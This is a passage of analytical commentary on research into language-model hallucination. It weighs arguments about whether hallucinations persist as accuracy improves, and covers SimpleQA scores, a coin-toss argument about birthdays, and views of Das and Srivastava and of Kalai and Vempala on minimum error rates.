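The summary argues against the expectation that hallucinations will disappear as models become more accurate. It states that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions depend on unavailable information, exceed the abilities of small models or need clarification. It also reports that some models come close to 100% on SimpleQA, whereas the best of the four models in the 2026 experiment answered 71% correctly. The summary does not name the high-scoring models or explain their scores, though web search could account for much of the difference. Better accuracy can therefore remove nearly all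 errors on a fixed set of answerable questions, but the summary's argument applies to the much wider range of questions that people ask.

The coin-toss argument responds to Haupt's doubt about whether classification is difficult, but it assumes that facts are independent and that the model answers without looking anything up. It therefore doesn't cover birthdays that a model can infer or look up.

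Das and Srivastava make the general defence most strongly, arguing that their conclusions and those of Kalai and Vempala would still hold in more realistic settings, and might become stronger, because models also hallucinate in ways the theory leaves out. Including more kinds of error can only raise the total, but a realistic setting also includes relations between facts and access to outside sources, both of which can lower it.

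Kalai and Vempala concede that the messiness of the real world might reduce the minimum error rate, and suggest that documents containing several facts could make a model less likely to hallucinate. For example, a biography that gives a birth year, a graduation and a first job lets a model connect facts that would appear unrelated in separate documents.
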